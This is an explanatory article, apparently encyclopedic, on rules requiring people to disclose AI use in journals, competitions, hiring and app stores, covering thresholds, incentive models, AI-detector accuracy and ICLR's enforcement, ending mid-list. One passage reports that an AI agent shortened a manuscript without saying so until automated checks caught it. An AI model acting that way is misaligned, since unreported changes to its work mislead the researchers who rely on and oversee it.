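# Rules Requiring Disclosure of AI Use in Journals, Competitions, Hiring and App Stores: What They Ask, Whether They Work and How Breaches Are Judged

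## What a disclosure rule is and why evaluators ask for one

An AI disclosure rule requires people who submit work for judgement to state whether, or how, they used artificial intelligence to make it. Academic publishers and computing societies wrote the first widely copied rules in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Similar rules now apply to some competitions, job applications, and online game and app stores. They all rest on the idea that whoever judges a piece of work should know how it was made, but it is hard to decide how much of that information matters to each kind of judge.

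Two papers from October 2026 show the range of AI use that researchers disclose. *Polar* (2026) describes a system that ranks cyber threats using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers state that they used AI mainly to polish the language and check the grammar, and they list a dozen things they did not use it for, including proposing hypotheses, implementing the method and interpreting results. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied why a small game-playing program loses skill when the game does not pause for it. They disclose that AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on a computer) proposed and criticised experiment designs, wrote the scripts, launched and monitored the runs, and drafted analyses.

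A reviewer learns little from the first statement that could change a verdict. Better grammar rarely makes an experiment wrong. The useful part is the list of denials, which the reviewer has to take on trust, and which follows almost item by item the task list in ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, the rule of a large machine-learning conference. So it is hard to tell a considered answer from a completed form. (One remark does look considered: the researchers explain that "evidence synthesis" in their topic means integrating evidence and has nothing to do with fabricating data.)

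The reviewer learns from the second statement where to look for mistakes. If agents wrote the analysis scripts, there could be a mistake in code that no author typed. Shin and colleagues report that they fixed the plan of every experiment in advance, tried each analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results, and had an automated check compare every reported number with the logged files. They also report two errors that these checks caught, including a draft in which an agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so. A reviewer can ask about all of this. Neither statement gives much idea of how well the researchers themselves can program. A journal hardly needs to know that, but it is the main thing an employer would want to know when reading the same scripts as a work sample.

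### Terms and policies

Papers, contest entries, job applications and apps are all evaluated work, meaning that someone submits them to a person or body that accepts, ranks, rewards or rejects them. The AI-use statement is the text, form field or label in which the submitter discloses AI use, and it can be part of the work itself. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), written for a planned standard for research articles, counts as disclosure any information about AI use that authors give for transparency, whether in the main text or in a separate statement. Some laws instead require the evaluator to disclose AI use to the person being evaluated. Ontario's, for example, makes larger employers say in job postings whether they use AI to screen applicants.

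An evaluator who worries about AI has four policies to choose from, and disclosure belongs to only one of them.

- **A ban.** *Science*, for example, did not accept AI-generated images when Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, compared journal policies.
- **Permission without disclosure.** Turner (2026), in *I’m Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, reports that the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* takes this line. Its editor, Harlan Krumholz, holds that authors answer for what they publish in any case, though AI that forms part of the research still belongs in the methods section.
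- **Permission with disclosure.** This is the usual position in medical publishing, where ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, tells journals to require a statement at submission.
- **Redesign of the test, so that AI use no longer matters.** An employer might replace a take-home exercise with a supervised one, or give every candidate the same AI tool and grade what they do with it.

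Institutions combine these policies. *Science* paired its ban on AI-generated images with a disclosure rule for AI help in writing. The policy also determines what an evaluator can infer when a submission has no statement about AI. Under a ban, submitting without a statement amounts to claiming that nobody used AI. Under a disclosure rule, it amounts to claiming only that any use fell below the level the rule covers. If AI use is permitted without disclosure, the evaluator can infer nothing from the missing statement.

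### The five choices in every rule

Whoever writes a disclosure rule makes five choices, some of them by omission: what kind or amount of AI use requires a statement (the disclosure threshold), how detailed the statement must be, who sees it, whether anyone checks it, and what the sanction is for breaking the rule.

Disclosure rules set their thresholds in different ways. Sage, an academic publisher, sets its threshold by type of tool. *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* requires disclosure for generative tools such as ChatGPT but not for assistive ones such as Grammarly. That distinction is easy to apply but likely to become harder, because the two kinds of tool are merging. Avi Staiman, who runs an academic editing company, points out in *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use*, on The Scholarly Kitchen, that researchers can use the AI built into ordinary office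 software without fully realising it. *Nature* sets its threshold by task and exempts "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to human-written text. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS, another machine-learning venue, based its threshold on how AI affected the research. Authors did not have to declare help with writing, editing or formatting that left the method and the originality of the research unchanged.

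A threshold could also depend on how much of the work the human did. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks. Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. The researchers then varied the level of human involvement. Ratings rose by 0.49 points on average when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by 0.44 when the human did most of it and checked the output closely. The gap between those conditions is nearly as large as the gap between proposing hypotheses and finding literature, so a rule that only lists tasks leaves out much of what readers want to know. The respondents came through the researchers' own networks and mailing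 lists and disagreed a good deal among themselves, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the direction. One problem with a threshold based on involvement is that only the author knows how closely anyone supervised the AI.

Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) reports a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear on when they should disclose AI use. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025) found the maxim "When in doubt, disclose" among editors of health-education journals, along with unclear ideas of when a statement is necessary and how much it should say. The maxim probably leads anxious authors to disclose any use of AI, however small, without changing what other authors disclose.

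The second choice, detail, can matter as much as the threshold. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, wants authors to say which tool they used and how. The World Association of Medical Journal Editors goes further and asks for the prompts behind any newly generated text. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently mandate detailed statements, and opens with one that goes as far as admitting to asking a chatbot for words the author could only recall by their definitions. At the other end, the physicists in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) state in two sentences that they used agents for "experimental planning and execution", among other things. That is about the same kind of use as in the game study, but the statement includes neither a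 model name nor an account of any checks. (The agents are the subject of the paper, so a reader has other places to look.)

When rules don't specify how much detail to give, authors can disclose very little. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined the policies of four large computing societies and found that none specified what a statement must contain. They also found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to a single conference. The statement was thorough, with a description of the tasks, a list of things the AI had not done and an acceptance of responsibility. But the researchers ruled out shared authorship as the explanation, and a statement used in 95 unrelated papers can hardly describe how AI contributed to any one of them.

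The third choice is who sees the disclosure. ICMJE wants it in both the cover letter, which goes to the editor, and the paper itself. Two proposals would treat editors and readers differently. Hosseini and colleagues would make disclosure of language help voluntary and hide it from editors and reviewers until publication, because reviewers who see it may guess that the author is not a native English speaker and judge the paper more harshly. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, would give editors a full account every time and tell readers only about AI use that could have influenced the science. The two sides disagree about whether to treat editors as a possible source of bias or as the people who most need the facts. Which side is right depends on the size of the disclosure penalty, meaning how much an AI-use statement lowers an evaluator's judgement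 of the same work, and experiments are needed to measure that.

Anyone can check that a disclosure statement is present, but to check that it is true, an evaluator needs drafts or logs, a conversation with the submitter, or an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether AI produced a text, image or video. Detectors produce false positives, meaning that they wrongly attribute human-made work to AI. Turner raises the more basic difficulty that a detector cannot reconstruct how a work was made, since someone may have asked a chatbot for the whole argument and then written every sentence alone. These difficulties are also why the disclosure rate needs to be distinguished from the compliance rate. The disclosure rate is the share of all submissions that carry an AI-use statement, which can be counted. The compliance rate is the share of submissions with AI use covered by the rule that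 disclose it. It can only be estimated, because its denominator includes submissions whose AI use was not disclosed.

Sanctions range from a request to add the missing statement to rejection, retraction or exclusion. Under the ICMJE guidance, which is typically loose, nondisclosure "may require corrective action" and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". It leaves those circumstances to other sections on misconduct and corrections. Publishers and research bodies are trying to agree on at least some of these choices. They plan to refine a draft "Vancouver Standard" for research articles between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026).

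### What the disclosure is for

Evaluators give five main reasons for wanting a statement, and the reasons do not support the same rule.

Most journal policies put accountability for errors first. Software cannot answer for a mistake, so a human must. But if the authors answer for every error anyway, a disclosure statement adds nothing to their responsibility, as Krumholz argues. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) offers a better argument, which is that the statement serves as a record when something goes wrong. It helps an investigator understand what happened and supports due process for the accused. That seems right, but it justifies requiring disclosure only for uses that can put an error into the work, such as analysis, code or references. The record would also serve this purpose if only the editor saw it.

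Reproducibility calls for a similar threshold but much more detail. Anyone who wants to repeat a study that relied on agents needs to know which ones it used, and Shin and colleagues even give the date on which they switched from one model version to the next. Help with grammar doesn't need to be disclosed for this purpose. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, an analysis of biology preprints, found that an AI-use statement did not reliably indicate that a paper also shared its code or data, even when the statement named the tool and its purpose. A journal that wants studies to be replicable therefore has to ask for code, data and other necessary materials separately.

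When a disclosure rule is meant to keep a contest fair, the threshold for disclosure is lower, because any help that could raise an entry's ranking is relevant. Grammar polishing hardly matters in a cybersecurity paper but could matter a great deal in an essay prize. Fair comparison also depends on everyone answering truthfully, because if only half of the entrants who used AI disclose it, the judges may end up putting that half at a disadvantage for being honest.

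Evaluators also ask for disclosure when they need to infer a person's own skill, as with a hiring test or an admissions essay. An employer uses the test only as a sample of what the applicant can do, whereas a journal judges the result and can mostly ignore the author's own skill. A program that an AI agent wrote and that runs perfectly could therefore be fine in a published study and still be nearly worthless as evidence that an applicant can program. The right threshold for disclosure depends on the skills the job needs. AI help with prose conceals something important about an applicant for a copy-editing job, but probably very little about a statistician. If the employer's staff all work with AI, the employer may want to know how well the applicant directs it, in which case a full account of the AI use becomes part of the evidence in the applicant's favour.

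Consumer choice is the only one of these reasons for disclosure that doesn't involve assessing quality. A customer may refuse even good AI-made art out of concern for artists' jobs. For customers to have that choice, the disclosure must be public and they must see it before they pay, which is why the game store Steam shows developers' disclosures on its sales pages. It makes sense to require disclosure of the AI uses buyers care about, presumably the pictures, voices and text in the product more than the tools that helped someone write its code.

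### Breach, misrepresentation and fraud

Undisclosed use is AI use that a submitter did not state even though a rule required it. When it comes to light, people usually know only that someone broke a rule, but they tend to call it "fraud".

Suppose AI agents ran the experiments for a paper, and the journal requires authors to disclose this. If the authors leave the statement out, they commit a breach, though they may have innocently misread the threshold or overlooked the form. If they write that they used AI only to polish the language, they also make a misrepresentation, a false statement about the work. This too can be an honest mistake, for instance when the author who fills in the form does not know what a co-author did. It becomes fraud when they know the statement is false and make it to gain something, such as a publication, a prize or a job. Courts generally require further elements,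 for example that somebody relied on the statement, and these vary between countries.

Each of these can occur without the others. An applicant who certifies that a chatbot-written sample is all their own work has misrepresented it, even if the employer has no AI rule. Authors can also disclose every use of AI and still publish invented data. ICLR's 2026 policy has one clause on disclosure and a separate one against false claims and fabrication, which applies whether or not anyone used a language model.

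Research institutions have a further category, misconduct, which US federal regulations define as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A missing AI-use statement fits this definition poorly, but using AI-invented references or data without checking them fits much better, because the regulations cover recklessness as well as intentional deception. Resnik and colleagues argue that doing research with AI without reviewing its output is reckless in this sense. They also concede that charging a scientist with misconduct over what an AI agent did would be new, and that institutions would first need clear guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

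## The incentive to stay silent, and the limits of detection

An author who has used AI in a way that a disclosure rule covers can report it or say nothing. Reporting it costs the author the disclosure penalty, c. Silence costs nothing unless someone finds out, so its expected cost is the chance of discovery, q, times the sanction, S. An author who cares only about the result discloses when

c < q × S

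An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the incentives can favour silence. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 100 points to its author, and disclosure lowers the chance of acceptance by five percentage points, so c = 5. The journal discovers 1% of silent users (q = 1%) and takes away the whole value of the paper when it does (S = 100). The author then loses an average of 1 point by staying silent and 5 by disclosing. For disclosure to be the better choice, the journal would have to discover more than 5% of silent users, impose a sanction worth more than five papers (a ban of several years, perhaps), or reduce the loss from disclosure to less than 1 point. Hosseini and colleagues' plan to hide language help from reviewers until publication is a way to lower c, which is often above zero in experiments with human evaluators.

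*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists much the same factors among those writers weigh: how detectable the AI use is, the penalty for a false claim, and the harm they expect from disclosing. It adds that disclosure can make a writer look honest, and that writers may be influenced by how often others disclose.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work out a fuller version for platforms such as YouTube. Viewers value content with an AI label at a fraction f of its quality v. If a creator conceals AI use, the platform detects it with probability β, viewers then apply a further discount k for the broken trust, and the platform adds a penalty p. Production costs and commission drop out of the comparison, and disclosure pays when

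v(1 − f) < β × [v(1 − fk) + p]

This is the same inequality with the sanction split into lost trust and formal penalty. At Wu and colleagues' example values of β = 0.6 and k = 0.8, and with no formal penalty, a creator discloses only if labelled work keeps at least 77% of viewers' regard. At a detection rate of 1%, far below any they consider, that threshold rises above 99%, so almost nobody discloses. They also make the generous assumption that creators whom the platform wrongly flags can clear themselves without losing anything.

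In their model, as AI content gets better, a platform that wants to maximize its earnings lowers the penalty for concealing AI use from one high enough to deter it, to a moderate one, to none. An app store that earns its money from commission is in much the same position, but a journal has other reasons to enforce its rule.

This reasoning leaves out honesty. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes the data scientist Alex Glynn, who objects to calling nondisclosure a "cautious approach" and says "I would describe it as a lie." An author who agrees has another reason to disclose, but it would change the decision in the example above only if it were worth more than 4 points.

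Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, models how a team shares the loss of reputation from disclosing AI use. An unsigned statement reveals that one of n authors used AI but not which, so it spreads the loss, s, over all of them. If they stay silent, readers still suspect with some probability r that they used AI. Each author therefore loses (s/n)(1 − r) more by disclosing than by staying silent. If s = 5 and readers suspect nothing (r = 0), a solo author loses 5 points and each of ten coauthors loses half a point. The model predicts that larger teams will disclose more, but Fourie's data on economics working papers don't support this. Solo authors disclosed more often in the raw figures, and the difference vanished once Fourie compared papers by the same economist. The term r still seems important, because it makes the penalty for disclosing depend on how much evaluators suspect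 people who say nothing.

### Why silence does not give authors away

If evaluators thought badly enough of silence, nobody would need a disclosure rule. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller whose box holds up to 100 apples and who may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. The most a silent seller could then have is 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by disclosing. The same reasoning applies to each lower number until buyers correctly assume that an unlabelled box is empty, a process economists call unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

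By this reasoning, authors who used no AI would say so to set themselves apart. Those who used it only for grammar would disclose this next, because otherwise evaluators would group them with people who generated whole sections. Eventually only the heaviest users would stay silent, and everyone would know that silence meant heavy use.

The argument fails at its first step. Grossman's buyer can open the box and count, and the seller can guarantee the number, but anyone can write "no AI was used" and an evaluator usually can't check. A false denial does turn a breach into a misrepresentation, which may bring a heavier sanction, but at a 1% chance of discovery, even doubling the sanction adds only 1 point to the expected penalty. Since users can deny AI use about as easily as non-users, an evaluator learns little from a denial. Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can tell when the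 salesman is withholding something, and a reader who sees no AI-use statement can't tell whether there was anything to disclose.

When few AI users disclose, readers can infer little from a missing disclosure. If 60% of authors use AI and one user in 40 discloses it, which is about what one estimate of actual behaviour suggests, then 98.5 of every 100 authors are silent, and 58.5 of those used AI. The missing statement therefore lowers the probability that an author used AI only from 60% to about 59%. If one user in eight disclosed, it would still be 57%. For it to fall to 20%, five users in six would have to disclose.

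An evaluator who knew these figures should be suspicious of everyone, which would lower the disclosure penalty. With s = 5 and r = 0.59 in Fourie's formula, disclosing loses a solo author about 2 points instead of 5. That is still double the expected loss from silence in the example. Real evaluators are probably less suspicious than this. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which people with unfavourable information withheld it and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes.

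Authors who worked without AI could restart the unravelling by proving it, for instance with dated drafts or a screen recording, but proof takes effort. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that complete unravelling is possible only if the burden of disclosure never exceeds the value of the information. If evaluators mark down silent papers by 59% of a 5-point penalty, an author gains about 3 points by proving unaided work, and many people would not record months of writing for that.

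A full account of AI use can be just as hard to produce. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) records a discussion among journal editors at which an audience member said they had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges while formulating mathematical models, and could no longer reconstruct which had contributed what. The threat of sanctions would not have enabled that author to give a complete statement.

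### How undisclosed use comes to light

Some authors have left evidence of AI use in a manuscript by pasting in a chatbot's opening pleasantry, or its remark that it is a language model, along with the paragraph they asked for. This is about the best proof an editor can have, since anyone can read the phrase and there is rarely an innocent explanation, but it proves AI use only for that passage.

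Invented references are nearly as easy to check, because an editor can look up whether the cited paper exists. Chatbots are known to produce them, though an author can also copy one from someone else's bibliography. The editor may not have to determine which happened, because citing a paper that nobody could have read is itself a fault the editor can act on.

Picture, sound and video files may hold evidence of AI use. Some generators attach a signed record of the file's origin in the C2PA format, and some embed a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which people don't notice but the maker's software can detect. Either one is strong evidence that a particular tool made or altered the file, but the absence of both means little because many tools add neither. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of credits for AI-made posts on social media, recommends keeping authenticated records of this kind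 separate from creators' own statements and from detector verdicts. To show why, it describes a creator who, when asked which AI techniques they had used, chose "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images.

Evaluators can also ask the submitter for evidence. An illustrator may have the layered drawing, a photographer the camera's original file, a programmer the revision history, and a novelist a folder of drafts. These files can settle the matter in minutes, but an honest entrant may have thrown them away, so it is fairer to tell entrants in advance which files they must keep. That would also make unaided work easy enough to prove that evaluators could infer something from an entrant's silence.

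In a follow-up interview, the evaluator asks the submitter to explain choices in the work or to change a piece of the code on the spot. This works well for employers because it tests the skill they care about, regardless of whether AI wrote the sample. It is less useful to journals, because an author may understand every line of a paper that an AI agent drafted, and a nervous author may struggle to explain a paper written without AI.

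All of these methods take time or luck. Detectors are quick and cheap, so institutions use them first. But as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, they give no evidence that anyone can check. Plagiarism software shows the copied source next to the suspect passage, while an AI detector gives a verdict and a score, which leaves the accused with nothing specific to answer.

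### How accurate detectors are

The usual way to measure false positives is to run a detector on text from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) did this with 1,992 passages ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Epoch AI, a research institute, used 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and tested the detector versions of June 2026. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used several years of applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The table gives the share of human-written texts that each commercial detector wrongly attributed to AI.

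| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, range over six genres | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% | – |
| Isley and colleagues, per applicant | 0.3% | 0.8% | – |

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in a test of 200 texts. The leading detectors now perform much better than guessing, so the common claim that detectors hardly do is out of date for these products.

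Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which matters to anyone who screens tens of thousands of submissions. Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off score that worked best for each detector on each genre in their own sample, which an institution can't do with texts of unknown origin. Isley and colleagues report the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay. Each applicant wrote five, so the detector had five chances to be wrong about the same person.

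In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed at most 1% of AI passages produced by a plain request, but between 10% and 18% in a harder condition. Detectors can also disagree. In a check that accompanied *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled 108 of 500 articles human-written, although Pangram had labelled all 500 AI-generated.

Institutions can move a detector's cut-off to reduce false accusations, but the detector will then miss more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions first decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, then set the cut-off to stay within that limit and check how much AI text the detector still catches. Of the detectors they tested, only Pangram still worked well at a limit of 0.5%.

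Free tools are much worse. RoBERTa, an open-source detector in the same comparison, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. An editor who picks a checker from a web search can't count on the accuracy shown in the table.

People guess less well than the leading detectors. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff's ratings would put them in the right order about 70% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. (GPTZero's verdict served as the truth here.)

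### Second-language writers and edited text

The best-known objection to detectors is that they disadvantage people who write in a second language. It goes back to a 2023 experiment, reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors misclassified as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that those detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its own product showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

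Newer evidence is more favorable to the leading commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants or among those who had submitted English test scores. But there were so few false positives overall that they could easily have missed a small difference.

The worry still holds for freely available detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates on the same documents ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. They then ran the detectors on the versions corrected by the company's human editors. One detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, and another's rose from 20% to 27%. The company forbids AI rewriting and lets its editors use AI only to catch mechanical errors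 such as faulty punctuation, so those detectors were probably reacting to style. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it doesn't show whether second-language writers fare worse than others.

AI detectors also often flag text that AI has only edited. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts, and separately had it write new abstracts from the full articles. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Of the newly written abstracts, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%. They asked the model to do more than correct grammar, so the figures for edited abstracts probably overstate the risk to someone who uses AI only to fix commas. Those flags aren't false positives, since the model did choose many of the words. But an editor can't tell from the score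 whether the author wrote a draft and had it polished or never wrote one.

The detector Pangram flagged 27% of unmodified theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but only 2% of those in chemistry. Nobody knows how these abstracts were written, so the gap could mean that theologians use more AI or that the detector wrongly flags their prose more often.

### From a flag to a finding

Even a detector that catches 90% of AI-written work and wrongly flags only 1% of human work can produce mostly false accusations if few people used AI.

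| Submissions that used AI | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 5,400 | 40 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

With 100 users, a flagged author is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The detector is the same in every row, so to judge how far to trust a flag, an editor needs a rough idea of how common AI use is among submitters. That can differ a great deal between a poetry prize and a set of cover letters.

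A correct flag still doesn't establish a breach, because the detector analyzes wording and the rule is about how AI was used. *Nature* exempts AI copy editing, so an author there could get a high score without having to disclose anything. Suppose half of the 1,000 users in the middle row used AI only for copy editing, and the detector flags them at the same rate as the rest. Then 450 of the 990 flags would involve use that needed disclosure. More than half of the accusations would be wrong, even though about nine in ten flags correctly identified AI use.

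The opposite error, missing AI use that did occur, is at least as serious. If an AI agent ran the analysis and the author wrote up the results unaided, a text detector has nothing to find, yet reviewers most need to know about this use. Fourie's working papers suggest that this is common. About four in five of the disclosures that could be classified mentioned coding, data work, literature search or analysis. A detector trained on economics prose flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. About one in eight of the papers it did flag disclosed AI use, so the detector and the disclosures largely captured different things.

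Even a good detector does little to raise q if institutions seldom run it or act on its results. If a detector catches 90% of AI text, but a journal scans one submission in ten and pursues one flag in ten, q is 0.9%. Many institutions do less than that. The editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* relied heavily on authors' honesty and identified no reliable procedure for detection or enforcement. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but it ran no detector and had no systematic way to deal with violations.

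An institution could raise q at once by punishing everyone the detector flags. With the detector in the table, each author who wrote unaided would face a 1% chance of losing 100 points. That is an expected loss of 1 point, the same as the AI user faced at the start for staying silent. Karr and colleagues recommend treating a flag as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories, any disclosure and the author's own explanation before deciding. The time this takes is one reason q stays low.

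## Rules at journals and conferences

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a few researchers listed it as a co-author, so journals had to decide who could be an author before they settled much about disclosure. Almost all of them ruled software out. COPE's *Authorship and AI tools*, a position statement in line with those of the World Association of Medical Journal Editors and the JAMA Network, says that software cannot meet the requirements of authorship because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences.

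These reasons all concern accountability, and none depends on how much the software contributed. ICLR's 2026 rules therefore required a human author even for research that a language model had produced from start to finish. Readers of such a paper would need the AI-use statement to learn that a model did the work, because the author list shows only who is accountable for it.

In January 2023, *Nature* and *Science* set different rules on whether authors could use AI at all. *Nature* allowed language models as long as authors reported the use in the methods or another suitable section. *Science* barred AI-generated text and figures. According to Nair (2026), in *Publisher AI Policies Have Changed. Your Disclosure Practices Probably Haven’t*, a guide from the editing company Enago, *Science* treated their use as misconduct on a par with image manipulation. Editors could hardly have enforced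 the ban, because the detectors of the day were unreliable. Since November 2023, *Science* has accepted AI-assisted text if authors state the tool, the version and in some cases the prompts.

Other bodies whose rules apply to many journals, including ICMJE and the computing society ACM, also allow AI use but require disclosure. According to Nair, about 70% of journals have adopted some policy on AI.

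### What five current rules ask for

The table compares five rules. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, revised its rule in August 2026. Its entry is based on RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), which describes the new rule for each use of AI. The entries for Elsevier and ACM are based on Nair and on the University of Göttingen's author guide, *AI Transparency Requirements for Journal Submissions*.

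| Rule | What needs a statement | What the statement should contain | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | AI assistance in general | How the authors used AI | Cover letter, plus acknowledgments (writing) or methods (data and analysis) |
| Elsevier | Every submission needs an answer, even if the authors used no AI | A description in the authors' own words | Submission form, plus a section before the references |
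| ACM | Any use of generative AI | Which parts of the paper AI helped with | A section of the paper; conference forms also ask |
| JAMA Network | Every permitted use except grammar and spelling checks | Tool, version, maker, dates, how and where the authors used it, acceptance of responsibility | Acknowledgments, methods or figure legend |
| ICLR 2027 | 12 listed tasks, with 16 more recommended | No fixed content, but there is a sample text | Submission form, plus a section of the paper |

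Elsevier requires every author to answer a question about AI use, so an author who wants to hide it has to enter a false answer, which turns a breach into a misrepresentation. Where a journal only has a policy page, the same author can leave the statement out. The policy of JMIR Publications (2023), which publishes digital health journals, has taken a similar approach since October 2026. Authors now answer a dedicated question about AI at submission and again at resubmission, and the publisher prints the disclosure. A direct question prompts honest authors who would otherwise have forgotten and removes most of the innocent explanations for failing to disclose, though it doesn't make a lie any easier to catch.

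The JAMA Network asks for the most detail, including the tool, its version and the dates of use. The dates are useful because companies change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An ordinary disclosure can fall far short of this standard. In RheumNow's summary, for example, the author discloses using AI to "research and organize this content" and accepts responsibility for its accuracy, but gives no tool, version or date.

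Some rules cover AI use in writing but not in the research itself. The University of Edinburgh's *Here’s what the publishers exactly said about AI use* reproduces one publisher's policy that "only refers to the writing process" and leaves out AI tools that analyse data. If the purpose is accountability for errors, disclosing AI use in analysis matters more than disclosing it in writing. The omission is probably because publishers had chatbots in mind when they wrote such rules, and in 2023 authors mostly used chatbots for writing.

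Some venues also forbid uses of AI that others don't require authors to disclose. Kretschmer, for example, discloses that an AI model helped generate the bibliography of *On AI Disclosures*. ICLR would recommend that disclosure but not require it, while the JAMA Network doesn't let authors use AI for references. Someone who resubmits a rejected paper elsewhere may therefore have to rewrite the disclosure statement and, for a paper like this one, redo the reference list.

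Even the people who write guides to these rules get them wrong. The University of Göttingen's guide tells authors that *Nature* makes no distinction between kinds of AI assistance and wants even proofreading disclosed, although *Nature* exempts copy editing. (That is a reason to check the guide's account of ACM and Elsevier against their own pages before submitting.)

### How ICLR's rule changed

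ICLR has changed its disclosure rule twice in about a year and has published an account of how it enforced the rule, so it is the best example of what such a rule does in practice.

In August 2025, ICLR announced a policy on language models for its 2026 conference. Authors had to disclose any use of a model, both in the paper and on the submission form. They were also responsible for everything they submitted, including any falsehood or plagiarism that came from a model. The organisers based the disclosure rule on a line in the conference's code of ethics about acknowledging all contributions to the research, so it began as a rule about credit. Breaking either rule could lead to desk rejection, which is rejection without a full review. Reviewers also had to disclose their use of language models.

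By November 2025 there were public complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, and ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers that made "extensive" use of language models without disclosing it. The rule had previously covered "any use". The organisers used detectors to select papers for closer review, but acted only if an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. This protected authors from false positives, but it also meant that authors who hid their AI use and checked its output carefully were unlikely to be penalised, because their papers contained no such evidence.

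In a retrospective on the review process, ICLR (2026) confirms that it enforced the policy mainly by flagging AI-written reviews and looking for references to publications that don't exist. The search for invented references worked in stages:

1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs went through the references that the software couldn't match. There were many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English.
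3. The programme chairs checked every flagged reference again, so that at least three people looked at each paper concerned.
4. The conference desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and gave its authors a way to appeal.

The conference desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or about 4%, for procedural and content violations combined. It doesn't say how many had invented references, or whether it rejected any paper only because the authors had not disclosed AI use. In practice, the penalties fell on the second part of the policy. The conference rejected papers with even one invented reference, including those with a complete AI-use statement, but probably sent papers with sound references to review even if they had no statement. That may well be the right priority for a conference that wants reliable papers, but it gave authors little reason to disclose.

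For 2027, every paper must have a section on AI use. The section doesn't count towards the page limit, and ICLR requires it while only recommending statements on ethics and on reproducibility. The new policy from ICLR also replaces "any use" with two lists of tasks. Authors must disclose AI help with:

- generating synthetic data, cleaning data, and qualitative data analysis
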